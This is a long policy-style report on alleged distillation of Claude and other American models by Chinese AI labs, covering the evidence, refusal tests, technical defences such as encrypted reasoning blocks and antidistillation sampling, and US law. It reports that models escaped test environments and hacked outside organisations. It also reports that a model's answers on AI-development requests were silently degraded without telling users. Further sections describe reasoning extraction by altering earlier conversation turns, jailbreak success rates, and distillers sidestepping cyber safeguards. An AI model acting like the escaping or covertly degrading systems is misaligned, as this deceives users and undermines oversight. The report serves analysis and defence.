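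DeepSeek's requests to Claude for grades and censored replies show that a distiller can choose what to take from a model. Grades can serve as the reward in RL, so DeepSeek could use Claude's judgement without copying its answers. Anthropic thinks the censored replies, on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to add a restriction to its own models.

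### Larger numbers in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger figures for some of them.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
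| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | No figure | No period |

Anthropic had already written to American lawmakers about Alibaba. According to Lawfare, the letter said that operators affiliated with the company had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The September report says that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day and that the company turned Claude's written reasoning into fine-tuning data for three generations of its Qwen models.

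These figures don't measure how many training examples each company obtained or how much of the activity was distillation. Most of Zhipu AI's exchanges went into cleaning up material it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Each relayed request gives a company an answer to sell as well as a possible training example.

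Several of the companies used the same resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which must make it harder to tell which company sent each request. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could train on those answers without sending Anthropic any requests.

Anthropic's claims about motives are more speculative. Xiaomi offered developers a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and most of its requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to gather conversations it could replay through Claude. Anthropic also says that MiniMax secretly owns a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and concludes that the purpose was to collect training data. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also own the reseller simply to make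 money.

### What OpenAI and Google observed

Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that on September 30, 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. The details are more tentative than the accusation. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests in which more than 4,000 users tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began on July 1, peaked on July 24 and 25, and had ended by July 28.

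OpenAI says that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of this effort, but it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. It has not said how many of the 4,000 users had links to Moonshot. It describes the attempts to extract reasoning as "not necessarily successful", and it did not establish that anyone trained a model on the results.

Such extraction was possible at the time. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After reporting the weakness to the companies, they could no longer repeat the attacks.

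Google has described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models. It blames companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the campaign targeted Gemini's reasoning and Google did not explicitly name those behind it.

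### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to develop K3 (Chiacu, Reuters). Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was not yet ready to say whether Moonshot had also copied OpenAI's models. Several researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

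The public evidence comes mainly from K3's answers. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research analysed many of them and found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found similar mistakes in earlier Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

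A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained on text that Claude wrote, but the mistake doesn't show how much or how the developer got it. Claude's answers are all over the web, where a developer can collect them by accident. The Jamestown Foundation accepts that some of the distillation behind the earlier mistakes may not have been adversarial. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Watermarks could be better evidence if the government published its analysis, although they too can reach a model through web text.

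Anthropic's September report supports a narrower claim than Kratsios made. It says Moonshot collected Claude's answers in the months around K3's release, but the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period went to Opus, a less capable model than Fable. Only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu AI's. OpenAI recorded the July peak more than a week after Moonshot released K3, so those requests can't explain how good K3 was at launch. Moonshot may well have trained K3 on Claude's answers, but there is little public evidence that it used Fable.

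### Zhipu AI and the search for hacking skill

The claims about GLM-5.3 are the most relevant to the safety argument because the distiller allegedly wanted a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, before releasing the model, Zhipu AI's researchers used public data on software flaws to write hacking exercises. They then collected solutions from the best model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade those solutions.

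Zhipu AI had tried Fable first. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse made the results worse, and that Zhipu AI's employees gave up on Fable and chose the two other models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic repeated its accusation in October, and Zhipu AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

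If this account is right, a teacher's safeguards can protect a skill from distillation when the distiller has to ask for that skill openly. But Fable's safeguards protected only Fable, and Zhipu AI got its solutions elsewhere. The industry as a whole is then protected roughly as well as the most weakly guarded model good enough to teach the skill. Nobody outside Zhipu AI knows how much of GLM-5.3's considerable hacking ability came from those solutions, and the account reflects well on Anthropic's own product.

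### Replies from China, and a company that abstained

The Chinese government has also rejected a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Moonshot's denial concerns one model and does not address Anthropic's later claim that Moonshot relayed customers' requests.

People who know the Chinese laboratories seem to accept that some of them distil. Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, described distillation as a quick remedy for a lack of good training data. Its writer had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. American developers can buy training data from specialised companies that pay engineers and consultants to produce it. China has no comparable industry, and one team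 there said the vendors it tried were a waste of time.

On this account, independent laboratories needed distillation most, because those inside large technology companies could use data from the rest of the business. This fits the February accusations well but the September ones poorly, since Alibaba and Xiaomi are both large technology companies and Alibaba's total was by far the highest. A large company may have plenty of data about shoppers or phones and still lack good examples of difficult programming.

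ByteDance appears not to have distilled American models on a large scale. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*). Stan notes that ByteDance is the only major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic has not accused of distillation, and that several smaller rivals Anthropic has accused have overtaken it. This would fit with distillation helping a great deal, but a single company is weak evidence. ByteDance differs from those rivals in many other ways, and the account of the ban is secondhand.

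### Did the campaigns make much difference?

CNAS argues that the accused companies must have benefited from distillation. They are technically skilled, well funded and in a ruthless market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation brought them nothing. CNAS adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread.

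This is good evidence that the companies expected some benefit. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the benefit, because the answers were cheap. The exchanges reported in February probably cost several million dollars, which a modest improvement in programming alone would justify.

Directly measuring how much distillation helps a Chinese model would require training the model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without them, and keeping everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they lack the developer's unfinished model, its private training data and the distilled answers. The two training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to the next model, since distillers keep changing their methods.

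Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming benchmarks than on tests of abstract reasoning. Distillation could produce that pattern, because science and programming skills may be easier to copy, but a decision to focus scarce computing power on the skills customers pay for could also produce it.

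The American lead, which tends to be about eight months according to CAISI (2026), is just as ambiguous. A steady lead might mean that distillation does little to help Chinese companies catch up, or that it keeps them from falling further behind, given how much less computing power they have.

Writing in Interconnects after the February report, Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would hardly affect its next model, but that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to meaningfully improve their models' later training. He estimated that these two companies' exchanges came to roughly 200 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, had 20 billion, and he considered a set ten times as large quite reasonable. Even so, he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities,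 partly because their published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that distillation might matter less to models near the frontier than to small ones, because DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than the other two companies, yet its models were among China's best. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. Until then, Sokhansanj favours acting against fraudulent access and holding back on stronger measures.

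Lambert and Sokhansanj both wrote before Anthropic published its September figures. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are about 80 times the total they were discussing, so it is no longer reasonable to call DeepSeek a minor user of Claude. But CAISI tested V4 in April, so the July exchanges can't have contributed to it. Lambert's judgement about V4 may still be correct, unless DeepSeek also ran campaigns that Anthropic missed or relied heavily on another company's models.

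Anthropic now says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI all extracted Claude's reasoning, which weakens another of Sokhansanj's points. In July, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining complete hidden reasoning, and argued that they received only the kind of output that any customer could get.

Distillation probably improved some of these companies' models, especially in programming and the use of software tools, but the available evidence is not enough to estimate the improvement in months or percentage points.

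### Interests and the charge of hypocrisy

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported American restrictions on chip exports to China, which it defended in its February report. Critics of the restrictions had pointed to DeepSeek's success with relatively little computing power. Anthropic replied that the Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them on this scale required advanced chips. So Anthropic has a reason to emphasise distillation and play down Chinese research. OpenAI competes with the same companies, and its memo to Congress accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work.

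The sceptics also have interests to protect. Lambert uses other models' outputs to develop open models, so he has a stake in keeping the practice acceptable. The accused companies have little to gain from admitting anything, because they risk the American sanctions that Bessent threatened in July.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on enormous quantities of other people's writing, often without permission. The Decoder mocked Google's and OpenAI's complaints about "data theft". Sokhansanj argues that American developers have benefited from published research, open-source software and their users' data, so it would be unfair to stop others from learning from them. The American companies also copy one another. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies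 distill other AI companies".

The charge is a good objection to the word "theft" and to demands for new property rights in a model's answers, but a weaker one to complaints about false identities, stolen payment cards or the secret relaying of customers' data. It doesn't affect the safety question, because a dangerous skill is equally dangerous whether or not the company that first developed it behaved well.

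### Do the resulting models refuse less?

Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models that other companies distil from it. This is certainly true of the filters and account bans. The best available evidence on refusals comes from tests of the models the accused companies have released.

The oldest of these tests, which CAISI ran in 2025, gave the most alarming result. When CAISI applied a common jailbreak to overtly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, an updated R1, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

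Newer models refuse much more reliably when someone asks them directly for help with an attack. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every such request. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's model complied with only 0.3% of them. But both models' safeguards failed almost completely against simple manipulation, as the table shows.

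CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results for Zhipu AI's model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building exploits. This may be because the tasks had no stated malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

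| Model | Direct harmful requests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (*Security Stress Test*) | Refused all | Attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Struppek and colleagues) | Complied with 0.3% | Complied with up to 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Refused most cyber requests | Refused none of ten exploit-building tasks |

For the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the American models with their external filters on, as customers use them, and ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded parameters. The results fairly compare what someone planning misuse would encounter, but they aren't a simple comparison of distilled and original models. They don't show whether GLM-5.2's own refusals are weaker than those of an American model without filters.

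The evidence on Kimi K3 has a similar limit. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by the British and American governments. But the tests were meant to measure skill, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) switched off the American models' external safeguards for them, so the results can't show which models refuse more often in normal use. According to Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the security company Frontier Security reported that K3 broke out of a British government test environment and concluded that it lacked cyber guardrails. Distilled models are not the only ones that break out, since models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also recently escaped from test environments and gone on to hack outside organisations, which K3 did not try to do.

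### Distillation or the developer's own choices

The accused companies' models do refuse harmful requests, so distillation has not simply produced student models without safety behaviour. DeepSeek gave R1 its own safety training, and the high refusal rates of V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro suggest that their developers also trained them to decline direct requests. The models could have learned some of this behaviour from Claude's refusals, but a company that collects mostly programming answers would receive few refusals.

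The weaknesses also have explanations that don't involve a teacher model. FAR.AI broke V4 Pro's safeguards with an unchanged public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek could have tested against V4 Pro before releasing it. A downloaded copy lacks external filters because the developer published the parameters, whether or not it distilled another model. Safeguards also vary among companies accused of distillation. CAISI found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, even though Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude as well.

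Distillation may still contribute indirectly. A company that gains a skill cheaply can release it before developing safeguards to match, whereas a company that spent a year developing the skill would have had more time to notice the danger. Training on thousands of harmless answers can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as the experiments with small models showed. Neither effect has been measured in these companies' models. A laboratory would have to test the same model for refusals just before and just after training it on Claude's answers, and again after its own safety training. The accused companies could run that test, but publishing the results would mean admitting to the distillation.

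## Whether distillation can be prevented, and at what price

Most countermeasures target the first two premises of the safety argument by making a teacher's outputs harder or more expensive to collect, or by leaving the student further behind its teacher. Keeping the best models away from distillers also weakens the fifth premise, because an attacker gains less from copying a weaker teacher. A closed model's developer can't weaken the fourth premise, because it has no way to stop someone else from retraining a student.

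### Locking up the reasoning

The leading developers hide their models' reasoning traces because student models learn so much from them. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, discussed below, notes that hiding the traces also makes it harder for customers to judge whether to trust an answer.

Hiding a reasoning trace is harder than not showing it, because the model needs its own earlier reasoning in a long conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company sends this reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted "thinking blocks". The software can't read them, but it returns them with each new message so that the model can continue its reasoning. Distillers discovered that they could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by altering the earlier conversation.

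Anthropic therefore now ties each block to the conversation that produced it. When a block comes back, the service returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before it have changed. On several of its newest models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller can't carry saved conversations over to a new account after a ban. OpenAI made similar changes in GPT-6.2, according to OKdiario. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it, and older models with weaker protections can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.

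Legitimate software also rewrites conversations. It may summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or add a tool halfway through a task. Anthropic offers new ways to make these changes, but developers have to adapt their programs to use them. Those who don't can let the service drop the affected blocks. The model then works without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. To limit the disruption, Anthropic at first applied the check only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to all accounts.

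### Keeping the strongest models back

A developer can also refuse to sell a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Distillers then can't collect its answers, but small companies can't use it to check their own software either, and most outside researchers can't study it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, but used classifiers, separate AI systems that sort requests, to flag those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. A distiller whose requests were flagged would therefore be training on a weaker model's answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

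The remaining sessions included some harmless work. One user who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had set off the cybersecurity classifier by asking for help with debugging. The same question went through in a new conversation.

The switches also make Fable 5 hard to evaluate. In one set of tests, it passed 22.0% of all tasks but only 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% overall. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score with the classifiers on can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them, and that turning them off means testing a model the public can't use.

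A further restriction caused much more anger. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, the technical document published with the model, that it was also limiting the model's help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems used for pretraining. It made the model's answers to these requests less effective without telling the user, rather than handing the requests over to Opus 4.8. This restriction was separate from the distillation safeguard, which was always visible, but it had a related purpose, which was to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models without equally strong protections.

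*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers a possible reason for the secrecy. Many automated jailbreaks work by trying thousands of prompts and keeping those that get through, and a visible block shows the attacker which attempts failed. But secrecy also prevents honest users from noticing and reporting mistakes. According to the essay, some AI safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the limits.

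Anthropic backed down within days and made the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired, as Willison (2026) reports. According to a comment on the LessWrong essay, the visible version had a much higher rate of false alarms. The commenter had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper.

### Why one request gives little away

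A customer who asks Claude why a payroll program rounds overtime incorrectly might run a payroll department or train AI models. The request is the same either way, so a developer trying to detect distillation has to look for patterns across many requests.

Distillers try to hide those patterns by spreading their requests across many accounts. CNAS cites one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Divided among 20,000 accounts, that would be about 150 a day each, which a busy programmer's software could easily produce.

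CNAS describes four kinds of evidence that can expose such a network: the content of the requests, who pays for them, where they come from, and how the accounts behave over time. Thousands of accounts might share payment details, use nearly the same wording, and all switch to a new model on the day it is released. Each of these has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest a single customer.

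However, a developer sees this evidence only for customers who come to it directly. Many companies use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share their requests with the model's developer. If a distiller divides the work among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of it. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many developers' models, can hide who the customer is by sending the requests from their own accounts. CNAS adds that cloud companies have less reason to look for distillers, since they profit from offering every popular model, including those of the companies accused of distilling.

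More sharing between companies would help, but the privacy promises also protect hospitals, banks and law firms. Anthropic's check on thinking blocks avoids part of this problem. It runs on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds too, and it compares the conversation automatically, so presumably nobody at Anthropic has to read it.

Once a developer finds a campaign, it can act against the whole network. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's weekly actions have affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts, and the company shares warning signs with other developers. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Since September 24, it has also charged for some blocked requests so that repeated attempts become expensive, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

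### What the developers measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large improvements in the autumn of 2026. The figures are their own.

| Developer | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from its service | 100 (baseline) | 1 to 10 |
| OpenAI | Successful attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
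| OpenAI | Successful attempts to recover reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic estimates a fall of about 90% to 99%, according to Reuters. The estimate covers real traffic, and the company attributes the fall to the restrictions on thinking blocks, the bans and a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. OpenAI's figures compare GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with GPT-6.2 Astra, and come from an internal test in which six AI models attacked its systems and adapted to the responses.

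If distillers got only a tenth or a hundredth as much reasoning for the same money, each token would cost them 10 to 100 times as much. A dataset the size of the one DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models would cost about $100,000 at Opus 4.5's output price. With that increase, it would cost $1 million to $10 million, which is too much for most criminal groups but not for a large AI company or a state.

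The fall in Anthropic's figure may also mean that some distillers went elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser, and that both companies relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this, but distillers would be expected to switch if only one good teacher model became harder to copy. OpenAI has since begun adding some of its new protections to GPT-6 Astra.

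OpenAI's percentages are success rates, so the number of successes also depends on how many attempts a distiller can make. A million attempts would succeed 2,000 times at 0.2%, compared with 540,000 times at the old rate. Bans and charges matter because they limit the number of attempts.

Neither company's figures cover records of past conversations, like those SenseTime bought from data vendors, or what a student can learn from visible answers, which any customer must be able to read. OpenAI's own study of exact reasoning traces suggests that a distiller may not lose much without them, unless the student will have a lot of computing power to use.

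The defences may also weaken with time. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic acknowledges it has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the company doesn't know how long the protection will last.

Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them, and some customers could be charged for those blocked requests. Anthropic also gives up revenue. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens. At Opus 4.5's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $5 million to $25 million, a small amount compared with Anthropic's spending on computing.

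### Answers that make poor lessons

Another approach is to undermine the second premise by changing the teacher's text so that people can still use it but student models learn little from it. If this worked well, developers could show customers their models' reasoning again.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is choosing its words. The method has two goals: the words should remain likely under the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a student that trains on them should get worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. It works in four steps:

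1. The developer doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it picks a small model to stand in for it, called the proxy.
2. It calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on the task, and saves a second copy with that change.
3. At each step of an answer, both copies compute their probabilities for the next word. If the worse copy finds a word more likely than the original does, training on that word will tend to push a student in the wrong direction.
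4. The teacher becomes more likely to choose such words.

The formulas are:

Δ = (log p(worse copy) − log p(proxy)) / ε

new probability = exp(log p(teacher) / T + λ × Δ) / Z

Each p is a model's probability for the word in question, ε is the size of the change in step 2, T is the temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Δ is an estimate of how much harm the word would do to a student. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to this estimate, and at λ = 0 the teacher generates text as usual.

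Suppose a teacher is partway through a calculation and can choose among three words. With invented values for Δ and a temperature of 1, the method changes its choice like this:

| Next word | Ordinary probability | Δ | With λ = 1 | With λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | 0 | 35% | 1% |
| then | 39.9% | 1 | 64% | 72% |
| violin | 0.1% | 2 | 0.4% | 27% |

The teacher model mostly swaps one sensible word for another when λ is low, but when λ is high it writes "violin" more than a quarter of the time. That would ruin the text for training a student model, but it would also ruin the answer for the user.

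Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The protection worked even though the proxy and the student came from different families. For comparison, they also made the teacher's text worse by raising its sampling temperature. Pushing the student's accuracy below its level before distillation this way reduced the teacher's own accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did the same damage to the student while the teacher still scored 70%.

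But few customers would pay for a model that deliberately makes extra mistakes. The method also must run the proxy twice for every word, which in this experiment added almost as much computation as running the teacher. With a teacher of several hundred billion parameters, the addition would be slight relative to the teacher's own computation. The researchers call their work a proof of concept.

Defenses against distillation can also make the model's text worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical traces, nonsense words and repetitive loops, while another method, Defensive Output Generation, changes the subject abruptly. The paper's own method concentrates its changes on the few sentences that matter most to the reasoning, so that they are harder to notice.

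Other researchers rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method meant to keep everything a human reader needs, and human judges found that the rewritten traces did preserve the original information. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, which is close to random guessing. Replacing only 30 tokens in each trace had little effect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to keep the teacher's reasoning fluent while making it less useful for training.

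*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found in 2026 that such defences are much weaker against students that adapt.

### Marks that reveal copying

A watermark can help a developer prove distillation, though it doesn't prevent it. The developer might secretly divide the vocabulary in half and have the teacher slightly favour one half whenever two words would do equally well. Readers won't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference.

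Suppose ordinary writing uses the favoured half 50% of the time and a suspected student uses it 52% of the time. In 10,000 words, the student would use 5,200 favoured words instead of the expected 5,000. If each word were chosen independently, chance would produce a surplus that large about once in 30,000 tries. Words in real text are not independent, so a careful test needs more text and a comparison with models known not to have learned from the teacher.

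A fingerprint works similarly but relies on a rare response, such as an odd answer to a question nobody else would ask. If another model gives the same answer, it probably learned from the teacher.

Watermarks affect users little if the preference is weak, but a weak preference is harder to detect. They also can't show how a company got the text, so they would be most useful to a court or a sanctions office alongside account records.

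### What the law already covers

Developers' contracts forbid most distillation of their models. OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using the company's outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in the LessWrong essay, ban developing competing products, and the ban appears to cover training any AI model. The essay calls this "absurdly broad". But a company that hides its identity by using a reseller is hard to sue, and someone who buys old conversations from a data vendor may never have accepted the terms.

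Intellectual property law offers developers less protection. Sokhansanj explains that copyright protects AI outputs only where a person contributed enough of the authorship, so a developer has a weak claim to text its model wrote. Copyright could protect the developer's software, but distillation doesn't copy the software. Patents don't solve the problem either, because a student model can imitate another model's answers without using a patented method.

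Trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A claim over a model's ordinary answers would fail because anyone with an account can get them. Sokhansanj accepts that hidden reasoning, which Anthropic says several companies extracted from Claude, may be different. Encrypting the reasoning traces looks like a reasonable step, so a claim limited to hidden reasoning might now succeed.

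Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law's ban on exceeding authorized access covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. A customer who only breaks the terms of service is therefore unlikely to be guilty of hacking. But a distiller who returns under a false name after a ban is getting around a barrier. In another case, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get records from a public website.

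### What Washington has done

On April 23, 2026, the White House issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). According to CNAS, it described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly based in China, to distil American models, and it previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and hold those responsible to account. The Associated Press covered the announcement in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Sokhansanj notes that the White House's technology director, Michael Kratsios, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem.

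H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Under the bill, the Secretary of State would identify and publicly name foreign entities that extract the capabilities of closed American models, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. The government could then freeze their assets or put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost about $35 million by 2031.

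The bill has not become law. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by early January 2027. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors are Republicans, but the unanimous committee vote suggests that the idea could survive the change of control.

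Sponsors from both parties introduced a gentler proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on October 22, and it is before a House committee. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The definition could matter a great deal if later laws use it.

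A rule that took effect on November 19 targets distillers' access to computing power instead. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been using such centres abroad to get around limits on chip imports. Lau and colleagues describe a push in Congress for tighter controls in the annual defence bill. These controls will probably hinder pretraining and large-scale RL much more than distillation, and may even make distillation more attractive.

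American developers have also begun to share information about distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were doing so by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The draft of H.R. 8283 and a House committee report both supported a government-backed centre for sharing this information. But cooperation among competitors can break antitrust law, especially if they move from exchanging warning signs to agreeing on which customers to serve. Sokhansanj proposes official guidance or a narrow exemption. An existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats offers a model, although Congress had extended it only to September 30, 2026.

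### The case for acting before the evidence is complete

CNAS argues that governments can't wait for a precise measure of how much distillation helps, which may never come. Meanwhile, a company keeps whatever it copies, and when it publishes a model, other developers can learn from that model. CNAS also fears that Chinese companies will copy American models just as AI begins to speed up its own development.

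Anthropic believes distillation also undermines chip controls by letting foreign companies close a gap that the controls are meant to preserve. Hansen wants to use the time gained to develop American models more safely, and software companies could use it to repair flaws.

Lambert, who develops open models, doubts that the American developers have told enough of the story to justify government action. If Chinese companies are only paying for ordinary answers in breach of the terms, he has little sympathy for the developers. If they are extracting hidden reasoning, he wants to know why the developers haven't stopped them. In June, he suspected that reasoning models naturally tend to reveal their hidden reasoning, and that fully preventing this would make them much less intelligent.

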